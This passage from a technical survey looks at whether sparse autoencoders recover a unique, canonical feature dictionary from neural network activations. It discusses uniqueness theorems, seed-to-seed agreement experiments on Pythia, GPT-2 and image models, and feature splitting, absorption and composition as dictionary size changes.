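These numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary, so falling short of them does not mean that the dictionary is ambiguous. Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments succeed with less data than their theorems require. Garfinkle and Hillar found in small simulations that success became almost certain with a small fraction of their own sufficient number. The counts are enormous mostly because they must rule out a rival that scatters similar vectors over as many combinations as possible, and there is no obvious reason for a trained SAE to do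 this.

The theorem for noisy data is closer to the situation of a real SAE. Garfinkle and Hillar show that if another dictionary reconstructs the data to within a small enough error, its directions must match the original ones to within a constant times that error. They also reduce the number of combinations that have to occur. As in the grid, it is enough that each feature is the only one shared by all the combinations that contain it. For 4,096 features, a suitable set of 4,096 combinations is enough, instead of all 3 × 10⁹⁶. But each of those combinations needs a huge number of codes. Even in Song and colleagues' toy case, the theorem requires 1,121 codes on each of 16 combinations. A random sample of 50,000 exceeds the total in the table but gives only 89 codes per combination, so it does not meet this requirement.

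Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for a slight overestimate of the number of features. In their general construction, each surplus entry in the rival dictionary removes k − 1 features from the guarantee. With 4,096 true features and k = 40, 106 surplus entries, an overestimate of less than 3 percent, would leave no features guaranteed.

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the conditions for uniqueness. It enforces k-sparse codes and reduces the reconstruction error, and they think it also encourages a "round-trip property", meaning that decoding a code and then encoding the result returns the original code. If this held for every k-sparse code, the spark condition would follow, because any two codes for the same vector would both have to equal the encoder's single output for that vector.

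But for an SAE trained on real activations, errors affect every part of this argument, and training can test the round trip only on codes similar to those that occur. Failing the round trip also proves little, because an encoder can fail even when the dictionary satisfies the spark condition. In the five-direction example, the dictionary satisfies the condition for k = 2, but the TopK encoder returned 4 and 3.5 when the correct code was 3 and 2.

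### Checking only the combinations that occur

Nelson and colleagues point out that two SAEs could have the same dictionary and still produce different codes. They prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. A small version of their construction has four directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first plus 1.4 times the second, but it is also the third plus the fourth. Both codes have two positive entries, so they are equally sparse and equally accurate. An L1 penalty would select the second code because its coefficients are smaller, but that choice comes from the method and may have nothing to do with the network.

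This shows that codes can differ even when dictionaries agree. It does not show that SAEs have this problem in practice, because Nelson and colleagues built the dictionary to violate the spark condition, and a random dictionary would almost never do so. In their abstract, they present the theory as showing that SAEs are "highly unstable", but an existence proof cannot support that claim.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique. It replaces the intractable isometry condition with a weaker one, the approximate restricted isometry property. This condition has to hold only for sets that combine the active latents of two inputs from the data, rather than for every set of 80 directions. Two latents that never appear together in such a set can overlap by any amount. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about other data, but a researcher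 can at least test the condition on a sample of these sets.

The theorem also has several assumptions about the codes:

- For every latent, there are two inputs whose codes have only that latent in common.
- No two latents always occur together.
- Whenever a combination of k latents occurs, its codes fill out some region of k-dimensional space, and do not all lie on a thinner surface.
- Reconstruction error stays below a fixed limit on every input.

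Nelson and colleagues had to strengthen the third assumption after the paper was accepted. They found it was too weak while translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Lean proof starts from a consequence of the new assumption, and they prove by hand that the assumption implies this consequence. No sample of text is likely to confirm the assumption for a real SAE, since most combinations of 40 latents out of 4,096 probably occur only once, if at all.

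The limit on error is an even bigger obstacle. For activation vectors of length 1 and k = 40, the theorem allows an error of at most about 0.007, even with ideal isometry and codes as varied as possible. The typical error on Pythia is 0.41, about 60 times too large. With only the variety that the proof guarantees, the limit falls below 10⁻³³. The theorem is best read as describing what happens as the error approaches zero. It does not apply to any SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on real activations.

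Their measurements of isometry are still informative. For a set S of directions, they form the table of dot products, find its eigenvalues λ, and calculate

R(S) = average of (λ − 1)²

which is zero if the directions are perpendicular. To find difficult sets, they take the 80 latents with the strongest responses to an input before the encoder discards all but 40.

The ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia had an average R of 0.183. Nelson and colleagues also trained an "identifiable SAE", which allows negative code entries and is trained with a penalty on R. Its average R was 0.114, compared with 0.183 for the same design without the penalty. On DINOv2, an image model, the penalty reduced R from 0.159 to 0.130. The penalty had almost no effect on reconstruction error in either model, so SAEs can have better-separated directions with little loss in reconstruction accuracy.

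For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, R should be about 79/768 = 0.103. The latents that respond together in the TopK SAE therefore overlap much more than random directions would, and the penalty removes most of that excess overlap.

R cannot establish the isometry condition because it is an average, while δ depends on the worst eigenvalue. If one of the 80 eigenvalues is zero, the directions are linearly dependent and the code may be completely ambiguous, but this adds only about 0.0125 to R. A set of directions with a score of 0.114 could therefore have many zero eigenvalues, while one with a score of 0.183 might have none. For 80 random directions, random matrix theory puts the eigenvalues between about 0.46 and 1.75, so δ is about 0.75 even though R is low.

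A better check would be to sample many pairs of inputs, combine the active latents within each pair, and report the smallest and largest eigenvalues found. Each calculation uses a matrix of at most 80 × 80, so it would take little compute. If the smallest eigenvalue were near zero, the codes of the inputs that produced it would be in doubt. A good result would apply only to the pairs sampled.

### Ruling out dictionaries of other sizes

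The theorems so far compare dictionaries with the same sparsity level and, apart from small excesses, the same size. A sceptic could reply that a dictionary of another size might describe the network just as well. Peng and colleagues answer part of this objection. Their exact model, introduced earlier, has M directions with at most K active on any input. They call a rival dictionary efficient if it meets any one of these conditions:

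- It has the same size M and the same maximum K.
- It never needs as many as K active entries, whatever its size.
- It has fewer than M directions and always needs fewer than 2K active entries.

Peng and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that any efficient rival dictionary that describes every activation vector exactly is the original dictionary with its entries reordered. A smaller dictionary would have to use at least twice as many entries on some input. The hardest part of the proof is showing that a rival with fewer than 2K active entries needs at least M directions. They link each original direction to the rival directions that rebuild it, then show that each original direction can be paired with a different rival direction it is linked to.

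Both dictionaries must satisfy the lower bound in the restricted isometry property. The data must also be "K-rich", meaning that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths that vary enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. This is a strong form of the coverage conditions above.

In the coloured-shapes example from Leask and colleagues, the nine-entry dictionary needs fewer active entries than the six-entry one. The theorem would rule out such an efficient rival if the data were rich, but they are not. If blue and square always have the same strengths when they occur together, all blue squares lie on one line, and a single direction can represent them. If the two strengths varied independently, blue squares would fill part of a plane, and the nine-entry dictionary would no longer be exact. A network could vary feature strengths independently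 and so rule out compound entries like "blue square", but nothing guarantees that it does.

Under the literal definition, no language model with a limited context length can be K-rich for any K above 1, because it has finitely many possible inputs and a finite set of codes always fits on a finite number of lines. This is a technicality, since Hillar and Sommer showed that finite data can be enough. The requirement that every combination of K features occur is a more serious problem. With 4,096 features and K = 40, there are 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations, and many of them would be contradictory or meaningless.

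Some combinations are impossible for logical reasons. A text cannot be about dogs without being about animals. If a network has a direction a for animals and a direction b for dogs, with strengths s and t, then for any positive number λ,

sa + tb = (s + λt)a + t(b − λa)

The right-hand side has a different dog direction, but both latents are active on exactly the same inputs, so neither sparsity nor accuracy determines λ. If a and b are perpendicular and λ = 1, the cosine between the old and new dog directions is only 0.71. Peng and colleagues accept that the directions are not strictly unique in such cases, but argue that the alternatives are equivalent because each latent still detects the same thing. That is reasonable for finding out which concepts are present, but less reassuring for editing the network by moving activations along the dog direction.

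Theorem 1 also does not cover a dictionary that has more than M directions and needs K or more active entries. Peng and colleagues use further results, which they call the recovery principle, to predict how dictionaries of different sizes should be related.

### Why training can miss a unique dictionary

Even if only one dictionary fits exactly, another may score better on the training objective. This happens with an L1 penalty in the example of animals and dogs. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1 in a text about dogs. The correct code has a penalty of 2λ, where λ is now the penalty weight. A single latent for "dog and animal" in the direction (a + b)/√2 needs a strength of only 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ. A dictionary with this latent and the ordinary animal latent rebuilds texts about dogs and texts about other animals perfectly. It is the same size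 as the correct dictionary and has a lower loss, but its animal latent is off for texts about dogs.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that this holds generally for dictionary learning with an L1 penalty. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when some other latent is active. Latents don't merge in this way if each covers its full range of strengths while the others are off, as independent sparse features do. In a hierarchy, a child feature is active only when its parent is, so the method breaks up the hierarchy even if the network represents parent and child as separate directions. Different runs might all learn the same merged dictionary, and their agreement would then reflect the penalty, much as agreement between runs of PCA reflects PCA's rules.

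Dorrell also examines extremely wide dictionaries. With at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N activation vectors, the learning problem has a convex form in which every local minimum is global, so in theory training can't get stuck in a worse solution. But as the dictionary widens towards this limit, its categories become finer until each direction in which there are data has a separate entry. The result would resemble the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues warned about, which reveals no structure.

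Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, give conditions for an SAE to recover the true features of a toy network in superposition. The SAE needs a sparse activation function and at least as many latents as features. The features must also be so rare that practically every nonzero input contains only one. Cui and colleagues prove that the solution is unique in the limit of extreme sparsity if the SAE has exactly as many latents as features.

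They also describe the conditions as necessary, on the basis of small counterexamples. The counterexample for rarity has an error. It places three features in two dimensions at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), activates the first two, and reports that the SAE detects only the first, but multiplying and applying ReLU correctly gives both. Activating the second and third would have shown a failure, because they cancel and leave the zero vector. Even then, a valid counterexample shows only that recovery can fail when features are less rare, not that it must. Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered their toy features well with 3 out of 16 active at once.

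Training can also stop before it reaches the correct solution. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that spurious local minima exist even when an SAE has enough latents to recover every feature. Their simplest example has two features, two latents, and an encoder that keeps only the larger latent value. If the first latent responds more strongly than the second to both features, the encoder always keeps the first, and that latent's dictionary direction settles at a weighted average of the two features. The second latent is never active, so it gets no gradient. The correct solution has a lower loss, but gradient descent cannot reach it by small steps. This helps explain why some designs restart inactive latents or give them an extra training loss.

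### What a satisfied condition proves

A random dictionary passes many of these tests. Its spark is as high as possible with probability one, and its expected R of 0.103 is better than the 0.183 of the TopK SAE trained on Pythia. The random decoders that Korznikov and colleagues froze in place would therefore score very well, although their directions have nothing to do with the network. Spark, coherence and isometry describe how well a set of directions can keep sparse codes apart, so they can't show whether the directions came from the network.

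The uniqueness theorems provide that information only by assuming that the activation vectors are sparse combinations of a fixed dictionary. Peng and colleagues say that Theorem 1 does not prove the existence of atomic features, and that one could take the strength of its conclusion as a reason to doubt this premise. For the SAEs on Pythia, the premise would require every activation vector to lie in one of a finite number of 40-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional space. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained there had a mean squared error of 0.148, so about 15 percent of the squared length of the activation vectors remained unexplained. The remainder might consist of rarer features, noise, or structure that is not sparse, and none of the theorems can be used to determine which of these it contains.

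Even if a dictionary is exact and unique, the network may not have learned it. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that used a random matrix to compress small patches of natural images to half their original dimensions. Sparse dictionary learning on the compressed patches gave directions that looked like noise. But when the experimenters compared the codes with the original patches, they recovered the same edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. The random matrix had preserved the sparse structure, as expected from the earlier algebra for an untrained layer.

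## Retraining with different random seeds

No theorem can yet certify the dictionary of a real SAE, but anyone with enough compute can retrain the SAE and check whether it learns the same dictionary. If a network has a canonical basis and the training method reliably finds it, runs that differ only in their random seed must learn the same directions, though possibly in a different order. Nelson and colleagues call such agreement a "bare minimum" for research that aims to uncover a network's true mechanism, since two different answers cannot both be right. Disagreement between runs does not by itself rule out a canonical basis, because the training method may have failed to find it.

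### Comparing the directions

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a network, a layer, a training set and the SAE's settings, and keep them all fixed.
2. Train several SAEs, each from a different seed.
3. Match the latents of each pair of SAEs by the cosine between their directions.
4. Count the matches above a threshold, usually 0.7, or average the cosines over all matches.
5. Run both SAEs on the same new inputs and check whether matched latents are active together.

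Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, train every SAE on the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differ. Any disagreement between the SAEs can therefore be attributed to those weights. But the test is lenient, because a canonical basis should also stay the same when the data is reshuffled.

Two runs are enough to estimate how much of a dictionary reappears on average, but they provide little information about any one latent. A latent that turns up in half of all runs has a one-in-four chance of turning up in both of two further runs, and would then look perfectly reliable. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 SAEs and compared one of them with the other 95. Under their 95 percent rule, they call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 91 of the 95 and unstable if it has a match in at most 4.

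There are two common ways to match latents. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine. Nearest-neighbour matching simply takes the most similar latent in the other SAE, even if another latent has already been matched to it. Suppose two small dictionaries have these cosines:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
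| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Nearest-neighbour matching sends both a₁ and a₂ to b₁. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, because that pairing totals 1.65 and the alternative only 1.00. In ordinary SAEs, the choice of method makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost identical sets of matched latents, and Paulo and Belrose's main figure hardly changed when they switched methods.

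Song et al. and Nelson et al. average absolute cosines, which treats opposite directions as a perfect match. This suits an SAE whose activations can be negative. In a standard TopK SAE, the signed cosine is safer because opposite latents move the reconstruction in opposite directions.

### What a cosine of 0.7 means

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which sounds like a poor match. But in 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. The best of *m* random directions in *d* dimensions has a cosine of roughly

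√(2 ln m / d)

with any given direction. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions this is 0.16, and the exact average is slightly lower. A cosine of 0.7 therefore practically never happens by chance.

The 0.7 threshold also has some empirical basis. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines of matched latents formed two clusters, one high and one low, and 0.7 separates them reasonably well. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lowered the stable fraction for every type of SAE but didn't change how the types ranked.

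Still, two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 can differ substantially. About half of one direction's squared length is orthogonal to the other, since 0.7² = 0.49. Two latents that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can even be perpendicular to each other, because each can be about 46 degrees from the third on opposite sides. Finding a match for a latent in every other run therefore doesn't prove that all the runs learned the same direction.

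### How much of a dictionary comes back

Paulo and Belrose match latents once by their dictionary directions and once by their encoder directions, the rows of E that determine when each latent responds. They count a latent as shared only if it has the same counterpart in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 8 billion tokens at the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared the 30 percent mentioned earlier. On Pythia, the overlap fell as the dictionary size or k increased, and rose with longer training.

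They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. Around 35 percent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If each latent had an independent 42 percent chance of reappearing in each run, the share missing from all eight would be 0.58⁸, or about 1 percent. So latents must differ greatly in how reproducible they are.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this difference on layer 7 of GPT-2, using TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They found that 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent unstable, and that the average latent reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. With more training, the unstable share fell but levelled off near 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. Undertraining may explain some of the disagreement in shorter runs, but it doesn't seem to explain the remaining 8 percent.

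Song and colleagues report a mean similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This mean and the figure of 42 percent shared could both describe the same pair of dictionaries, because the mean doesn't determine how many pairs pass the threshold. Suppose two dictionaries have ten latents each. If four matched pairs have a cosine of 0.98 and six have a cosine of 0.68, the mean is 0.80, but only 40 percent of the pairs pass. If eight pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and two have 0.20, the mean is still 0.80, but 80 percent pass.

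In the real experiments, the threshold accounts for only part of the gap. Song and colleagues' published similarities imply that more than half of their pairs had a cosine above 0.7. They used dictionaries half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, studied a different part of the network, chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each type of SAE, and didn't require the encoders to agree. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows that the encoder requirement can make a large difference. In SAEs trained directly on images of handwritten digits, 48 percent of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7, but fewer than 2 percent did when the encoders also had to agree.

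Common latents tend to recur across seeds more reliably than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, latents active on fewer than 2.4 of every million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for latents active on more than about 27,000 per million. Too few training examples may explain the low similarity of the rarest group, since each of its latents would have been active at most about 1,200 times in 500 million training tokens. This explanation is less convincing for GPT-2, where the average unstable latent was active on 0.18 percent of tokens, or 1.8 million times in a billion, although a few very active latents could be raising that average.

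Unstable latents on GPT-2 also tend to respond to different things than stable ones. Automatic explanations mentioned a "substring" for 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones, whose explanations more often described phrases and grammatical roles. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88 percent accuracy from the explanations alone. But a latent with a clear meaning may still not reappear in another SAE. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, yet its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

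The unstable latents are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they span similar subspaces in every run, as we would expect if the SAEs were dividing up the same region in different ways.

### Whether matched latents do the same thing

People use an SAE to interpret an input by looking at the input's code, so the codes from different SAEs have to agree too. Nelson and colleagues matched the directions of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and used the matches to align their codes. The matched directions had a mean cosine of 0.81, but the number of latents active in both SAEs was only 0.40 times the number active in at least one.

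Each SAE has 40 active latents, so an overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 are the same. This is far more than chance, since two random sets of 40 from a dictionary of 4,096 would usually share one or none. But changing the seed still replaces about two fifths of the active latents for a typical token.

Part of the disagreement must come from latents whose directions did not match well, but the encoders could also contribute. To test this, Nelson and colleagues computed new codes from the same dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that adds one latent at a time to reduce the remaining error. On one kind of synthetic data, this raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91 for SAEs that allow negative activations. For the TopK SAEs on Pythia, it lowered the overlap to 0.35, so a more careful search for codes did not help while the dictionaries still differed. Allowing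 negative activations on Pythia raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 latents out of 40, but slightly increased the reconstruction error.

Another way to compare two matched latents is to remove each one and see whether the network's output changes in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) did this with the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each latent and its match from another seed, Li subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first latent's change. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when the second SAE had fixed random directions.

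Li also derives a formula for the error at the layer itself, before later layers process the change. Let c be the cosine between the two directions, ρ the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations across all tokens, and r the size of the second list divided by the size of the first. The relative squared error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

For fixed c and ρ, this error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². An error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least 0.87. A pair that just passes the usual threshold of c = 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, even if the two latents are always active together in the same proportions, so they are related but not interchangeable.

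Identical directions are not enough either. Li made copies of SAEs that kept every dictionary direction but moved the encoder rows to different latents. None of the pairs passed, even though every pair had a cosine of 1.

### How much of the disagreement is the tool's fault

SAEs trained with different seeds can learn very different features even when the data have a true sparse dictionary. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated 768-dimensional data with about 60 features active at a time and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size. With 3,072 equally common features, the TopK SAE's directions had a mean cosine of 0.98 with the true ones. With 12,288 features, the mean cosine was 0.18, hardly better than random directions. Recovery also got worse when some features were much more common than others.

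Having the wrong number of latents can also reduce the similarity between seeds. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 80 latents for 800 true features, the mean similarity between seeds was only 0.60. Each run could represent only some of the features. Researchers don't know how many features a language model has, so they can't tell whether its SAE is in one of these situations.

Choi and colleagues tried to improve the tool by removing the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, finds each input's sparse code by solving a separate optimisation problem, then updates the dictionary. It re-estimates the active coefficients without the L1 penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and penalises latents that are active together and have very similar directions. ConSDL recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings.

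On activations from two image models and two language models, ConSDL's directions had a mean cosine of 0.84 between seeds, compared with an average of about 0.71 for six types of SAE. The activations of matched latents had a mean correlation of 0.78, compared with about 0.57 for the SAEs. Some of the usual disagreement therefore seems to come from the way SAEs compute codes and not from the network. But ConSDL still falls well short of full agreement on real activations, even though it succeeds on every synthetic dataset. Choi and colleagues suggest that real networks may have more features, a greater imbalance between common and rare ones, or structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions. Only the last would be evidence against a canonical sparse basis.

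Duplicate latents can raise the measured agreement between seeds, so agreement figures are hard to interpret without a count of duplicates. Choi and colleagues also tested ConSDL without the coefficient correction and the similarity penalty. On the image model CLIP, this reduced version's directions had a mean cosine of 0.84 between seeds, but about three quarters of its 12,288 latents were near-copies of others. If every run makes many copies of the same few directions, the copies match one another and raise the average, even under one-to-one matching. The full method had a lower mean cosine of 0.78, with only one duplicate.

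### Agreement that comes from the method

Starting every SAE from the same weights is the simplest way to get misleading agreement. Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE can reconstruct well while many of its directions barely move from their initial values, so a common start can be enough to make two dictionaries look alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same weights. Matches between SAEs in that collection, such as those from neighbouring layers, probably depend on this common start.

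The training loss can also produce agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on GPT-2, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single dictionary to work at several values of k.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
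| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

The L1 SAE is by far the most consistent but has the worst reconstruction. It may be consistent because the L1 penalty favors one code when several fit the data equally well. In the earlier example of four directions in a plane, two codes were equally accurate, and the penalty favored the one with smaller coefficients. Every seed would lead to that same code, but the agreement would come from the penalty and wouldn't be evidence about the network. The trade-off between consistency and reconstruction isn't absolute, though, since JumpReLU matched the explained variance of the second TopK SAE with a third as many unstable latents.

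Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were the most consistent types on Pythia-160M, so L1 SAEs don't always agree more across seeds. Their standard ReLU SAE had many latents that were almost never active, which lowered its average consistency. Training choices may affect consistency as much as the type of SAE does.

Several methods make SAEs trained with different seeds agree by restricting what they can learn. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of data points, with no negative weights. In practice, they average the centres of 32,000 clusters of activations instead of individual data points. In the version they recommend, each direction can also deviate slightly from such an average. On DINOv2, the mean cosine between seeds rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, with almost the same explained variance.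 Two older factorisation methods were equally consistent but explained only 55 and 67 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that the stability of archetypal SAEs across seeds is an artifact of how they are initialized and how researchers measure stability. The cluster centres stay fixed during training, and in Fel and colleagues' published code each direction starts exactly at one of the centres. If two runs use the same list of centres, they begin with the same dictionary whatever the seed. The directions also crowd along a single axis, which accounts for about 17 percent of the dictionary's total squared length, compared with 0.7 percent for TopK. This can raise the cosine similarity even between unrelated latents.

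The constraint may still be useful. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, ran them through image models and checked whether each type of object had its own latent. Accuracy was about 95 percent for archetypal SAEs and about 81 percent for standard ones. This is better evidence for the archetypal SAEs' directions than agreement between seeds, because it compares the directions with something outside the SAE. However, Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

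In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train the latents in a fixed order, so that the first few must reconstruct the activations as well as they can, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. On Gemma 2 2B, the early latents matched more closely across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower. Because the loss imposes the order, and a canonical basis leaves order arbitrary, two runs are no closer to the network's features just because their latents come in the same order.

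Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live latents that met the strict definition across three seeds from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But at k = 40 it left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller improvement than the change in percentages. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helps mostly by reducing the dictionary to a better size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar features, but they did not test this.

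A more direct approach is to train SAEs to agree. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) train several SAEs side by side and penalise them for having dissimilar directions. This improved reconstruction on GPT-2 by up to 21 percent, so it may help SAEs learn. But because these SAEs were trained to agree, their agreement is not independent evidence of a canonical feature basis.

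Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool latents from many runs after training. They remove near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 latents that reappear most often and briefly train the resulting SAE. Because they selected latents for stability, the new SAE has few unstable ones. They did not select for reconstruction, but the new SAE still explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This suggests that the reproducible latents are enough for reconstruction at that level, although further training made some of them less reproducible again.

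### Why agreement is not sufficient

Independent SAEs can learn the same wrong directions even when training doesn't reward agreement. Marks and colleagues trained pairs of ordinary TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions. The more similar a latent was to one in the other SAE, the more similar it tended to be to a true feature, with a correlation of 0.63. But each SAE had a cluster of up to about 15 rarely active latents that closely matched latents in the other SAE and did not match any true feature. In a real network, where the true features are unknown, someone relying only on agreement would have mistaken these latents for true features.

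Agreement and recovery were more strongly correlated across Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiments, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for codes. But these correlations compare whole dictionaries, and the experiments include many settings in which the SAEs fail completely. The correlations therefore support using agreement to choose between training methods more than they support trusting any particular latent. All of these synthetic datasets also have a true dictionary by construction, so they cannot show how often SAEs agree when there is none. The random-network control described earlier helps answer that question.

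Agreement between seeds is evidence only that a dictionary is unique, not that its features are atomic or that it is complete. If a network represents colours and shapes separately, SAEs trained with different seeds could still all learn the same dictionary of nine coloured shapes, none of them atomic. Two runs can also agree perfectly while missing the same information. The TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with k = 64 fail to explain about 11 percent of the variance in the activations, and matching their latents doesn't show what the unexplained part contains.

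## What happens when the dictionary size changes

Changing the dictionary size might expose compounds that every seed reproduces, because the network's features don't depend on the size the experimenter chooses. If a network has a canonical basis, a dictionary that is too small must omit or merge some features. A larger one should add the missing features and keep the rest, until extra latents have nothing left to represent. In practice, latents split, develop gaps and recombine as dictionaries grow, and researchers disagree about why.

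### Splitting, absorption and composition

Feature splitting is the simplest of these changes. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Splitting does little harm if the general latent survives alongside the specific ones, but often the general latent disappears. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with latents for "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question" but none for punctuation marks in general.

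In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. If a dictionary has one latent for female names and another for "Lily", the first may come to mean "female name except for Lily". The incentive is the same as for the "dog and animal" latent that the L1 penalty favoured in an earlier example. If the Lily latent's direction includes the direction for female names, only one latent has to be active instead of two. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". According to Shi and colleagues, average absorption rates in one set of dictionaries reached about 0.35, and rose as dictionaries became larger and codes sparser.

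A strong enough sparsity penalty can also remove the specific latents. *HiPACE* (2026) gives a formula for when this becomes worthwhile. Suppose *n* related features are active, and each adds an amount α in its own direction to a direction that they all share. A single latent for the shared direction has a penalty of λ and leaves a squared error of nα². Separate latents have a penalty of nλ and leave no error. The two costs are equal when

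λ = α²n / (n − 1)

and above this value the single latent is cheaper. With three active features and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375.

Composition means that one latent combines features that the network represents separately, like the "blue square" latent in Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes. Suppose the directions for colours and shapes are perpendicular, and a blue square activates "blue" and "square" with strength 1 each. The dictionary of six atomic latents needs both, so its L1 penalty is 2λ. In the dictionary of nine compounds, the "blue square" latent lies halfway between the two directions and needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape exactly, so the compound dictionary has the lower total loss. A penalty on the number of active latents favours the compounds even more, because only one latent is active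 instead of two.

An SAE with six latents can't learn all nine compounds, so here a larger dictionary makes the wrong answer possible. The sparsity level k also matters. With k = 1, a TopK SAE that learned the six atomic directions would lose half the squared length of every activation vector, while one that learned the nine compounds would lose nothing. With k = 2, both dictionaries have zero error, so the loss no longer favors the compounds.

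The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of properties. If the shapes also come in three sizes, there are nine atomic features and 27 combinations. With ten properties of ten values each, there are 100 atomic features and 10 billion combinations. No SAE has room for that many, but each increase in dictionary size makes room for a few more of the common combinations.

A lower loss is therefore weak evidence that a larger dictionary has found more features. Shi and colleagues describe a test with data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, where the true number of features is two. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss (error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary of two.

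### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so they could insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the error again. They call this stitching.

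If the error falls, Leask and colleagues call the inserted latent a novel latent, because it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already represented that information and the stitched SAE now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they classify latents by their highest cosine similarity with any direction in the smaller dictionary. On GPT-2, latents below 0.7 mostly reduced the error and those above 0.7 mostly increased it. On Gemma, the threshold was 0.4.

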